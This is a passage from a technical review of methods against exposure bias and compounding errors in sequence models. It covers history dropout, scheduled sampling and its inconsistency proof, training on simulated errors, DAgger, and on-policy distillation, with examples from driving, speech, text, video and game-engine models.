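The planner made the best predictions on recordings when its input included past motion, but it also drove by far the worst. Even without past motion, it used the car's current speed, acceleration and steering as shortcuts. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering angle in the input during one left turn, the planner drew a path that left the road, in effect extending the current turn of the wheel regardless of the map.

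They then hid each of these measurements at random during training, but never the position or heading. At run time the planner received all of them. Results improved by 1.2 to 7.0 points in all eight closed-loop comparisons, which covered two planners, two sets of scenarios and two kinds of simulated traffic. The planner trained with dropout was also less sensitive to changes in the car's measured state.

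The planner drove best with a high dropout rate. Its closed-loop score with replayed traffic rose from 81.7 at 25% dropout to 83.7 at 50% and 86.5 at 75%. If each measurement drops out independently, a 75% rate leaves the planner with none of the three in 42% of the examples.

Each possible shortcut was a separate input that Cheng and colleagues could remove completely, which fits Wen and colleagues' explanation of why dropout failed in their own robot tasks. But Cheng and colleagues left out past motion instead of applying dropout to it. Leaving out speed, acceleration and steering as well would have made little difference to the score in most of the four closed-loop tests, and would have improved it in one. On the harder scenarios, when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, the planner with dropout scored 72.7 and the planner given only position and heading scored 68.4.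 When the traffic reacted, they scored 61.7 and 63.1.

### Speech decoders

Copying is a particularly easy shortcut in speech synthesis. *Tacotron* (2017) cut sound into slices 50 milliseconds long that start 12.5 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring slices share three-quarters of their sound. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2020) explain in *MultiSpeech* that a decoder can predict the next slice well by copying most of it from the last one. The decoder may then never learn which letters it should be reading.

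Tacotron's decoder passes the previous slice through a small network called a pre-net, and training uses dropout to set a random half of the values in each pre-net layer to zero. The decoder therefore always receives a damaged history, never a completely blank one. This avoids the problem of a network learning separate rules for blank and complete histories, at least while dropout stays on.

Peyser, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Disentangled Speech Representations*, built a model that both transcribes and produces speech. They found that without dropout on the previous output, the decoder "simply learns to copy the previous frame". A dropout rate of 10% worked best for them. They mention this only in passing and give no scores, but they directly observed the copying that history dropout is supposed to prevent.

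Chen and colleagues found that even 50% dropout was not enough for Transformer-based systems with many speakers. Each slice of sound is represented by 80 numbers, which the usual pre-net first expands to 256 values. Dropout sets half of these to zero, but the remaining 128 or so can still carry most of the information in the original 80. Chen and colleagues narrowed the pre-net to 32 values and kept the dropout. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the complete system at 3.65, compared with 3.36 for a version with the usual wide pre-net. The margins of error overlap, but attention also followed the text more closely with the narrow pre-net. In the robot tasks too, a tighter limit on information helped when random blanks alone had not.

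Practitioners usually turn dropout off after training, but in speech systems they often leave it on in the pre-net. Kastner, Santos and colleagues (2018) did this in *Representation Mixing for TTS Synthesis*. They reported that corrupting the previous audio made their system much more robust, while corrupting the text input made the speech sound less natural. Both results make sense if the decoder relies too heavily on its own audio and needs the text to track its position in the utterance.

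Some developers keep pre-net dropout on for a different reason. *An investigation of phrase break prediction in an End-to-End TTS system* (2023) uses it to make the output vary from one run to the next. Dropout may not do this very well. In a test reported in *Flowtron* (2020), Tacotron 2 spoke the same sentence ten times with pre-net dropout rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, and changing the rate barely affected the variation in pitch. The range is too narrow to show what would happen with dropout switched off, but robustness seems the better reason for keeping it.

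### Missing words

History dropout for text began with the generators from the first section that learned to ignore a compact code for the sentence they were supposed to write. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried to make the generator use the code by randomly replacing a share of the previous words, 75% in most of their experiments, with a token for unknown words.

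This is usually called word dropout. Bowman and colleagues also tried standard dropout on the list of numbers that represents each word, but it did not help the generator learn to use the code. Removing whole words worked better than slightly damaging all of them, which is some evidence that the kind of blank mattered in Wen and colleagues' tests too.

Moderate word dropout can also make a model better at predicting text. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) cites an explanation based on n-gram models, an older kind of language model that predicts the next word from the last few. A model trained with missing words learns to predict from many different fragments of its history. In effect, it blends n-gram models of different lengths, a long-standing way to avoid relying too much on rare word combinations.

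That makes it hard to tell whether word dropout remedies exposure bias. It can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the model's own errors, and Schmidt warned against reading too much into such results. An unknown-word token also doesn't look much like a real mistake. To find out whether word dropout limits cascades, researchers would have to insert wrong answers into the histories of models trained with and without it.

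### Shortened histories

Removing items from a history can be harder to detect than replacing them with blanks. In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a recommender system on a large commercial platform. It tended to recommend items similar to the user's last choice. Users mostly choose from what the system shows them, and their choices become the history for the next recommendation, so the tendency can reinforce itself. Chang and colleagues removed the user's most recent items from the history during training but included them at run time.

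They illustrated the method with simulated users and ten groups of items. Each choice comes from the same group as the previous one with probability 0.7. Between items that are $k$ steps apart, the probability of staying in or returning to the same group is

$$p_k = 0.1 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which gives 70% for neighbours, 50% for items two steps apart and 22% for items five steps apart. Suppose training removes between zero and four of the latest items, each number equally often. A shortened history looks much like a complete one, so the model can't easily learn a separate rule for each case. If it can't tell them apart at all, its best prediction is to give the group of the last visible item the average of $p_1$ to $p_5$, or 41%. At run time it will still say 41% where 70% would be correct.

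By design, dropping history during training makes the model less accurate at predicting the next item and its recommendations more varied, and Chang and colleagues found both effects on real recordings too. In a four-week live test on the platform's home page, a measure of users' enjoyment rose by 0.12%. On a service for short items, where training removed up to 99 of the latest items, the measure rose by 0.56% and the variety of topics by 3%. These gains are small, but their margins of error exclude zero. The histories contained users' choices, not the model's mistakes, so the results are only loosely comparable to an error cascade. They also found that the method helped the network remember distant items, which may account for some of the improvement.

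*HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a recent version for AI agents, avoids the problem of separate rules in another way. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps from screenshots. Before training, they tested how much history worked best at each step. The amount varied, and sometimes the model did clearly better with less.

They then trained it with reinforcement learning. At each step, the model makes several attempts, seeing zero, one or two previous steps each time. Attempts closer to the recorded action get a higher reward. Training makes the better attempts more probable when the model sees the complete history. So if the model presses the right button without seeing the history, it learns to press that button when it sees the history too.

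| How training chose the history length | Correct steps |
| --- | --- |
| Always two previous steps | 51.0% |
| Zero, one or two, equally often | 50.5% |
| Increasingly often two | 52.4% |

Choosing the length evenly at random made the results slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues found that attempts with short histories deteriorated over time because the updates trained the model only on complete histories. Updating at every length raised the score to 51.6% but took 30 hours instead of 17. To fix this, they chose length $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\tau}$ and increased $\lambda$ during training. At $\lambda = 0$ the three lengths are equally likely, and at $\lambda = 1$ their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

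This schedule scored 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points higher than a fixed history on each of three benchmarks, a small but consistent gain. The benchmarks score each step against a recording, so they can't show whether the agent recovers better from its own mistakes.

### Masked and noisy video frames

Developers can apply the same idea to video by masking past frames during training or adding noise to them. The amount and pattern both matter because neighbouring frames are so alike. If training masks each past frame independently with probability 0.5, at least one of the last three frames stays visible 87.5% of the time, and a model can copy from it almost as well as from the most recent frame. Masking a run of consecutive recent frames would make copying much harder.

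Noise has a similar weakness. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and training adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This can hide small errors in fine texture. But a tint affects the whole frame, and averaged over a million pixels, the noise shrinks to

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.0001.$$

A uniform brightness error of 0.001 is ten times larger, so a model could still detect it and pass it on. To discourage colour drift, training would probably also need to vary the colour of whole frames, which is closer to simulating the model's errors than to hiding its history.

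Developers who train a video model on noisy frames must also decide whether to keep adding noise at run time. Without it, the model's own frames look cleaner than anything in its training histories, and the model may rely on them too much. Adding noise, however, removes some real detail, such as small print on a sign or the pattern on a shirt.

### What the history was worth

When a history contains information that the current input lacks, blanking it makes some training examples impossible to get right. For a model trained on log loss, the lowest achievable loss with history dropout is

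$$\min L_q = H(a \mid x, h) + q\, I(a; h \mid x).$$

Here $H(a \mid x, h)$ is the uncertainty about the next action $a$ that remains when both the current input $x$ and the history $h$ are known, and $I(a; h \mid x)$ is the information about that action that the history adds to the current input. Dropout therefore raises the training loss by $q \, I(a; h \mid x)$. This information includes misleading shortcuts as well as useful facts, since both predict the expert's recorded actions.

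Ordinary text generation depends heavily on the history. Bowman and colleagues trained a standard network on newspaper text and measured an average loss of 100 per sentence when the model could read the previous words and 135 when it could read none. Perplexity rose from roughly 116 to more than 600. Giving the model a code for the sentence reduced the loss without history to 125 and the perplexity to 380, still far worse than when it could read the previous words.

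Dropping history during training often hurts performance at run time, even though the history is then available and a network with enough capacity could in principle use it fully. The simulated HalfCheetah robot needs at least two images to estimate its speed, and its reward fell from 615 to 96 when training included dropout. ChauffeurNet has no separate speed reading either. When the trail is missing, its prediction for the car's next position spreads out along the road because the network can't infer the car's speed.

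Past actions can be the most useful part of the history for agents that carry out tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed past actions from the early layers of their phone agent's network, its accuracy fell much further than when they removed past screenshots. A record of past actions lets a driving policy copy its last use of the brake, but it also lets an agent booking a flight check whether it has already entered the departure city.

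## Can training on simulated errors teach recovery?

Training on simulated errors is a more direct remedy than history dropout, which never includes mistakes in the history. It puts mistakes into the training histories and trains the model to continue well from them. But every training example needs a target, and the recorded next step may no longer be right once the history has changed. In some fields, geometry, physics or a computer program supplies a new target. Ordinary text has no such source, and the results there are more mixed.

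### Steering back to the middle of the road

Around 1990, a small neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University by imitating a human driver. Pomerleau explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a driver who stays in the middle of the road gives the network no examples of how to return there.

Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more. These new images showed roughly what the camera would have seen if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. The target for each new image was the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

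Suppose that point lies 10 metres ahead on a straight road, and a shifted image puts the van 1 metre too far to the right. The radius $r$ of a circular path to the point satisfies $(r-1)^2 + 10^2 = r^2$, so $r$ is about 50 metres. The target changes from the recorded "straight ahead" to a gentle left turn.

After about five minutes of training, the network could drive the same road at up to 20 miles an hour, including stretches it had never seen. Pomerleau doesn't report results for a network trained without the shifted images, so we can't tell how much they contributed. The perturbed paths in ChauffeurNet work on the same principle, though, and they clearly helped.

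### Cancelling noise in a physics simulator

A learned physics simulator predicts how a material such as water or sand will move, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) represented each material as up to 20,000 particles. Their network used each particle's last five velocities to predict its acceleration. They trained it on single steps, but it had to run for hundreds or thousands. During training, they added small random errors to the past velocities and let these errors build up from one past step to the next, as they would when the simulator runs on its own predictions.

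Let $v$ be a particle's true velocity now and $v'$ its true velocity one step later. With a time step of 1, the usual target is the acceleration $a = v' - v$. If the noise adds $n$ to the velocity, the new target is

$$a' = v' - (v + n) = a - n,$$

which brings the particle back to the right velocity in one step. But the noise has also moved the particle, and a single acceleration can't correct both errors. Suppose a particle at position 10 moves at a steady speed of 2, and the noisy history puts it at 10.3 with a speed of 2.1. An acceleration of −0.1 restores the speed but leaves the particle at 12.3 instead of 12. An acceleration of −0.4 takes it to exactly 12, but its speed is then 1.7 and it will fall behind. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that correcting the velocity worked better.

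Long simulations were most accurate with an intermediate amount of noise, while single-step predictions got worse as the noise increased. *Differentiable graph neural network simulator for forward and inverse modeling* (2025) credits the method with cutting the error of long simulations by up to a factor of ten. *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026) applies it to collapsing soil, with the noise scaled to how much the velocities vary in the training data.

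### Noise on past video frames

GameNGen is a neural network that replaces the program behind the video game Doom. It generates each frame from the player's key presses and its own last 64 frames. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, added a random amount of noise to the past frames during training and gave the network the noise level. The target was still the clean recorded next frame, which remained correct because the noise didn't change what had happened in the game.

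Without the noise, picture quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, or within a second of play. With it, the game stayed stable for minutes. When human raters compared three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of play with clips of the real game, they picked the real one only 50% of the time. Because the network receives the noise level as an input, developers can set it to zero at run time without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of input. Valevski and colleagues found that a network trained with noise and run this way still worked much better than one trained without noise.

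GameNGen's noise may be enough to hide slow colour drift because it is added to a compressed frame, which has only 1,280 blocks. The maximum noise level is 0.7. If that is a standard deviation, the average noise over one frame is typically about 0.02 above or below zero. The success would be more surprising if the noise were added independently to each pixel, because it would then nearly average out and barely hide a slight tint across the whole frame.

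Noise of this kind teaches the network to repair degraded images, but not to correct errors in what happens in the game. Generated play soon departs from the recording because small differences in the player's speed add up. The network's frames are then clear but show a slightly different place. Noisy frames don't resemble that error, and the recorded next frame would be a bad target for correcting it, since the player would suddenly jump to the recorded position. GameNGen can also create an enemy when a player keeps shooting at nothing, because an enemy was usually present when the player shot in its training data.

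### Mistakes followed by corrections

A writer can correct a mistake in the text itself by saying that the last step was wrong and giving the right one. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such corrections helps. A program generated school-style maths problems in which some quantities depend on others. The most common mistake on these problems is to start calculating a quantity before finding the ones it depends on. Since the program sets the dependencies, it can produce this mistake at will and always supply the correct continuation.

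At the start of each solution step, the program had a fixed probability of inserting the name of a quantity that was not yet ready, followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then the correct step. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows their accuracy on 23-operation problems after training with real mistakes or with one of two easier-to-produce imitations. A model trained without mistakes scored 77.7%.

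| Inserted mistake | Inserted with 10% probability | 20% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quantity that is not ready | 90.6% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| A quantity from later in the solution | 90.1% | 91.0% | 61.1% |
| Any quantity the solution has not mentioned | 81.6% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those that saw mistakes saw fewer problems.

A model trained on many inserted mistakes can still avoid making them, because each correct option can remain more probable than any single wrong one. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and the program inserts a mistake half the time. Each correct option then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable option picks a correct one. When the program inserted mistakes 20% of the time, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem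 on average. Leaving the mistakes out of the loss made little difference.

In the second row of the table, some training targets are bad because a quantity from later in the solution can sometimes already be calculated, so the text retracts a correct step. This did little harm at low mistake rates, but at a rate of 50%, accuracy fell well below that of the model trained without mistakes. The third kind of mistake often involves quantities that the solution never needs. Models trained on correct solutions hardly ever calculated those anyway, which may be why training on this kind of mistake helped less at low rates.

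Noticing a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Ye and colleagues added an error detector to a model trained only on correct solutions and had the model rewrite any step the detector rejected. The detector was 99% accurate overall, but the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, also failed to teach correction. Retraining all the weights succeeded, using as much data as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be included in a model's initial training. That may be too strong for today's models, many of which learn to revise their reasoning through later reinforcement learning.

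### Scheduled sampling

Most text doesn't come with a program that knows the right next step. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, takes its simulated mistakes from the model's own predictions and leaves the targets alone. For each recorded sentence, training goes through the following steps at every position:

1. The model reads the history so far and predicts the next word.
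2. The loss compares this prediction with the recorded word.
3. A coin flip decides what joins the history. With probability $\epsilon$ it is the recorded word, and otherwise it is a word the model chooses.

Training starts with $\epsilon$ near 1 and then lowers it. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules for its value at update $i$:

$$\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci), \qquad \epsilon_i = k^i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}.$$

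The first falls in a straight line, the second exponentially, and the third slowly at first and then fast. With $k = 0.9999$ in the second and $k = 1{,}000$ in the third, both reach 50% after about 6,900 updates. After 3,000 updates, the second is at 74% and the third is still at 98%. After 10,000, the second is at 37% and the third is at 4%.

In image captioning, scheduled sampling with the third schedule raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the method helped win a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing words with random ones instead of the model's own choices gave 29.2. The sentence parsing score rose from 86.5 to 88.1, but Bengio and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gain came from exposing the model to its own mistakes or from reduced overfitting.

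The largest gain was in speech recognition, where the network labels each short slice of a recording with the sound it contains.

| History during training | Error after true labels | Error after its own labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, best schedule | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but the pattern is clear. Neighbouring slices usually have the same label, so the ordinary network relied too heavily on the previous label and too little on the sound. Scheduled sampling made the network much better when given its own previous labels and much worse when given the true ones.

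### When the recorded word is the wrong target

Suppose the recorded sentence is "The old man smiled." After "The", the coin flip selects the model's own word, "man", and the history becomes "The man". A good next word would be "smiled", but the third recorded word is "man", so training makes "The man man" more probable.

The same thing can happen with facts. If the record says "The capital of Australia is Canberra, home of the federal parliament" and the model writes "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the recorded continuation, "home of the federal parliament", places the parliament in Sydney. In Ye and colleagues' approach, the text would include a retraction of "Sydney" before continuing.

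This helps explain why, in Bengio and colleagues' experiments, training only on the model's own output ruined the captions but worked nearly as well as scheduled sampling for speech. Each speech label belongs to a particular slice of sound, so it is correct whatever the network predicted before. In a caption, one wrong word can change which words should follow.

*Dynamic Oracle for Neural Machine Translation in Decoding Phase* (2017) makes the same objection and reports that scheduled sampling did not work well for translation in its experiments. It proposes using a language model or an existing translation system to choose a more suitable word once the history has changed. *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) changes the simulated mistakes instead. One version searches for a whole translation that shares many phrases with the recorded one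 and takes replacement words from it, so the recorded targets are more likely to still fit. However, this leaves out the mistakes that take a sentence furthest from the record, which may be the most useful for training.

### Huszár's proof

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is statistically inconsistent, meaning that it leads to the wrong model even with unlimited data and a network that can represent the right one. The proof needs only two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with true distribution $P$ and model distribution $Q$.

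If the coin flip keeps the true first symbol, the model learns $P(x_2 \mid x_1)$ as usual. If it puts in a symbol $z$ drawn from the model, the recorded $x_2$ still belongs with the original $x_1$, which the model can't see. The targets that follow $z$ therefore have the distribution $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of second symbols, whatever $z$ is. With KL divergence as the measure of error, the whole objective is

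$$\mathrm{KL}\left[P(x_1)\,\|\,Q(x_1)\right] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[P(x_2 \mid z)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid z)\right] + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2 \mid z)\right].$$

The second term pulls the model towards the correct prediction, and the third pulls it towards a prediction that ignores the history. If the model has learned the first symbol correctly, the best compromise for the second is

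$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \epsilon\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2).$$

In a language with only the strings AB and BA, equally common, B always follows A, but half of all second letters are A. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the trained model writes B after A only 75% of the time, so a quarter of its strings are AA or BB, which the language doesn't contain. At $\epsilon = 0$, half of its strings are AA or BB. For longer sequences, Huszár suggests that the ideal network would count positions and ignore what it had written. Such a model recovers from every mistake because its earlier output doesn't affect what it writes next, but for the same reason it can't write a coherent sentence.

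Practical results can be much better than this. Under greedy decoding, the model in the example writes correct strings at any $\epsilon$ above zero, because B is still the most probable letter after A. Huszár suspects that training in the successful experiments stopped before reaching the optimum. Many of these systems also have an input, such as a photo or a sentence to translate. The more the input narrows down the next word, the less the model loses by not using its history. In the speech experiment, the best network did about equally well with true labels and with its own predictions, as expected if it made little use of either.

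### Worse translations from a correct history

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's prediction directly. They estimated how much each translated word depended on the source sentence and how much on the words already written. Ordinary models relied less on the source as the translation got longer. Models trained with scheduled sampling showed a smaller decline, so they did depend less on their history. Korakakis and Vlachos consider this good for translation, because the source never contains the model's mistakes.

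Scheduled sampling can, however, make a model worse at continuing from correct text. On German-to-English translation, an ordinary transformer scored 34.1 BLEU when it read its own output and 36.0 when it read the correct translation so far. After scheduled sampling, it scored 34.7 with its own output and 29.8 with the correct translation. Across two language pairs and two kinds of network, reading the correct translation raised the ordinary models' scores by about 2 points and lowered the scores of models trained with scheduled sampling by 3.8 to 5.2.

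A model that ignored its history would score the same in both tests, so Huszár's argument can't explain the whole drop. Korakakis and Vlachos attribute the drop to forgetting, since their models trained on correct histories before switching to scheduled sampling. Part of the drop may also come from the test, which has the model predict each word from the correct preceding words and then joins the predictions. A model that would write "man" after both "The" and "The old" produces "man man", even if the full sentence it would write on its own is fine.

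To limit forgetting, Korakakis and Vlachos added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_j^*$ is the value of weight $j$ after ordinary training, $F_j$ estimates how much that weight matters for predictions from correct histories, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It raised scores by a further 0.4 to 0.7 points on four datasets. These gains are consistent but small, and open-ended writing, where there is no source sentence to fall back on, would be a harder test.

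### Faster versions for transformers

Scheduled sampling is very slow for transformers because it gives up their parallel training. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, measured 0.13 training steps a second, compared with 47 for ordinary training. Their solution runs the model twice. In the first pass, the model predicts every word at once, each from the correct words before it. The method then randomly replaces some of the correct words with these predictions and trains the model on the mixture in the second pass. This runs at 35 steps a second. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes the two-pass approach as widely adopted.

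The simulated mistakes are less realistic, though, because the first pass predicts every word from a correct history, so one mistake never leads to the next. Repeating the pass lets mistakes build on one another. Duckworth and colleagues proved that if every word comes from the model and there are at least as many passes as words, the histories have exactly the distribution they would have in free running.

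More realistic histories didn't produce better models. On a dialogue task, ordinary training scored 14.1 BLEU. Training with half the words in the history replaced by the model's predictions scored 14.6, whether the model made one prediction pass or ten. When the model supplied every word, the score fell to 5.6. A likely reason is that the recorded targets fit a history less well as it departs further from the recorded text. On a summarisation task, a smaller model improved, but a larger one with beam search got slightly worse.

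Other variants change how often the model's own words replace reference words during training. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) raises the rate towards the end of a sentence, where mistakes have had more time to accumulate in free running. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases the rate on the model's confidence. Both methods make the training histories more like those in free running but leave the targets unchanged.

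### Learning from a frozen copy

GenTSE, a recent speech system (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the entire history and still does well. It picks one person's voice out of a recording of two people talking. One language model predicts tokens for what the person says, and a second turns these into tokens for the sound.

Li and colleagues first trained both models on correct histories. They then froze a copy of each, had the copies predict every token from the correct history, and continued training the originals with these predictions as their history. The training targets were still the recorded tokens. Because the copies didn't change, the simulated mistakes stayed the same while the models learned to deal with them.

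The system's word error rate was 17.2%, compared with 18.9% after the same amount of extra training on correct histories and 18.4% after a larger amount. Voice quality barely changed. Replacing every word had ruined the model in the dialogue task. GenTSE probably avoids this because it receives audio of what the person said at each moment, so the recorded token remains a good target even when the history is wrong. As in the two-pass method, its histories contain only separate mistakes, so these results don't show how well it recovers from mistakes that build on one another.

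### How realistic do the errors have to be?

Training on simulated errors lowers a model's error on simulated histories. It helps in use only if what the model learns carries over to the histories it writes itself. The captioning results give some idea of how much this matters, since training with random words produced less than a quarter of the gain from training with the model's own words.

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared four kinds of training noise, adjusted to have the same strength at the latest step. One affected only that step, one was the same at every past step, one was independent from step to step, and one accumulated. Training with noise that accumulated, as real prediction errors do, gave the most accurate long simulations.

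Simulated errors also can't prepare a model for changes that the designer didn't think of. Pomerleau's network learned to drive a dirt road with a ditch on the right. The shifted images showed the van in many positions, but always with the ditch on the same side. When the van drove back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because the network had been using the ditch to steer.

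Even a good simulation goes out of date, because the model's remaining mistakes change as it learns, while a fixed simulation keeps producing the old ones. Training on the current model's own mistakes avoids this problem, but those mistakes aren't necessarily more useful. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared their own simulator with a fluid simulator that trains on two consecutive predictions, so that its second input contains a real error. In their experience, such short runs can prepare a model for long simulations less well than added noise does, perhaps because errors have little time to build up over two steps.

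## What changes when a model is trained on its own full outputs?

A designer who simulates errors has to guess what a model's mistakes will look like. On-policy training avoids this guess because the current model writes whole sequences and learns to continue better from what it wrote. "Policy" is the robotics term for a model that chooses actions, and "on-policy" means that the training histories come from the model being trained.

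Scheduled sampling also puts the model's own words into the history, but it still trains the model to predict the next word of the recorded text, which may no longer fit that history. On-policy methods need feedback that fits what the model wrote. This feedback can come from an expert, a stronger model, a comparison with real data or a reward.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets its corrections from an expert. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

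1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Run the policy and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. The expert can also take control at random for part of each run, because the first policies are poor and reach states that a better policy would never visit.

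Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and training on more of those laps didn't help. The human's laps were nearly identical, so they contained few examples of getting back from the edge. With DAgger, which collected one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

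In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles well before reaching them. Its recordings never showed Mario pressed against an obstacle, so a policy trained only on those recordings stayed stuck when it ended up there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert then labeled those situations, and later policies learned to get free.

A third test, on handwriting, gives a rough idea of how much the mismatch reduces accuracy. A program that read each letter of a word separately got 82% of letters right. Using the previous letter as well raised accuracy to 83.6% when training used the correct previous letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger. So ordinary training gained less than half as much from the previous letter as DAgger did.

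The first section suggested testing whether an error is reversible by handing the sequence to an expert right after it. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that remains in such a test, over all the situations the policy reaches. Let $e$ be the policy's average rate of disagreement with the expert, now measured in the situations the policy itself reaches. Then over $T$ steps

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,e.$$

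To see why, suppose the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most $u$. The expected number of disagreements over all $T$ steps is $Te$, so going from no policy steps to all $T$ adds at most $uTe$ to the cost.

With $T = 100$, $e = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound for behavior cloning. If a mistake is irreversible, such as a robot dropping a glass, knowing what an expert would do next doesn't help, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

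The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because the two bounds measure $e$ over different situations. A policy may disagree with the expert more often near the edge of the road than in the middle. If its error rate in the situations it reaches itself were 0.02 instead of 0.001, the linear bound would also be 10. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant to the bound and requires some policy in the class to do well on all the collected data. It may also require a number of rounds proportional to $uT$, up to logarithmic factors, although the kart needed only 15.

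### Learning from a teacher model

For text, the expert can be a larger language model. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had a small student write an answer, then trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every position of that answer:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)\big)\right].$$

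Here $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the student's full output before position $t$. This quantity is the free-running error from the first section, averaged per token, with the teacher as the oracle. Ordinary distillation minimises the same quantity on fixed text.

The update treats the student's text as fixed data, ignoring how changes to the student affect what it will write. This keeps training stable and limits the compute it needs. It also prevents the update from lowering the loss by steering the student towards text on which it already agrees with the teacher, such as very short answers.

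Agarwal and colleagues distilled a model with 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On-policy distillation, which trains students on their own outputs, improved them on average 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school arithmetic. In summarisation, the smallest student trained on-policy with 5% of the articles and no reference summaries outperformed ordinary distillation on the full set.

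Some of the benefit probably comes from reduced overfitting rather than reduced exposure bias, since fresh text reduces overfitting regardless of its source. The arithmetic students trained on 1.28 million examples in total, but the fixed dataset had only about 5,300 worked solutions. A student limited to that dataset therefore trained on each solution about 240 times, while an on-policy student generated new solutions throughout. Overfitting is a less likely explanation in summarisation, where the full dataset is much larger and on-policy training still performed better.

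The choice of divergence also matters. The loss above penalises a student for missing words the teacher considers likely, whereas reversing the two distributions penalises it for writing words the teacher considers unlikely. A small student can't match the teacher everywhere, so the reversed version makes its answers less varied but often better. Agarwal and colleagues found that the reversed version worked much better for general instruction-following, and that both versions worked well for arithmetic.

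The one-token training that Chen, Zhao and colleagues used for image questions in 2026, described earlier, is a much shorter version of this idea.

### Matching real videos

After a video model generates a slightly wrong frame, many next frames would be acceptable, so there is no single correct one to train it on. In GameNGen, the recorded frame became a bad target once the player's position had drifted. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a particular target frame by comparing the distribution of generated clips with that of real clips.

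During training, their model generates a complete clip as it would in use, reading only frames that it made itself. A loss then measures how far the distribution of these clips is from the distribution of real videos. One of the three losses they tried is based on the KL divergence from the model to the data, computed after adding noise to both kinds of clip. Without the noise, it splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i} \sim p_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)\right],$$

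where $x_i$ is a frame and $x_{<i}$ the frames before it. The histories come from the model. Teacher forcing minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the data to the model, and that one averages over recorded histories. Both are divergences between whole videos, so what matters here is the direction.

Another loss trains a second network to tell real clips from generated ones, and trains the generator until the second network can no longer tell them apart.

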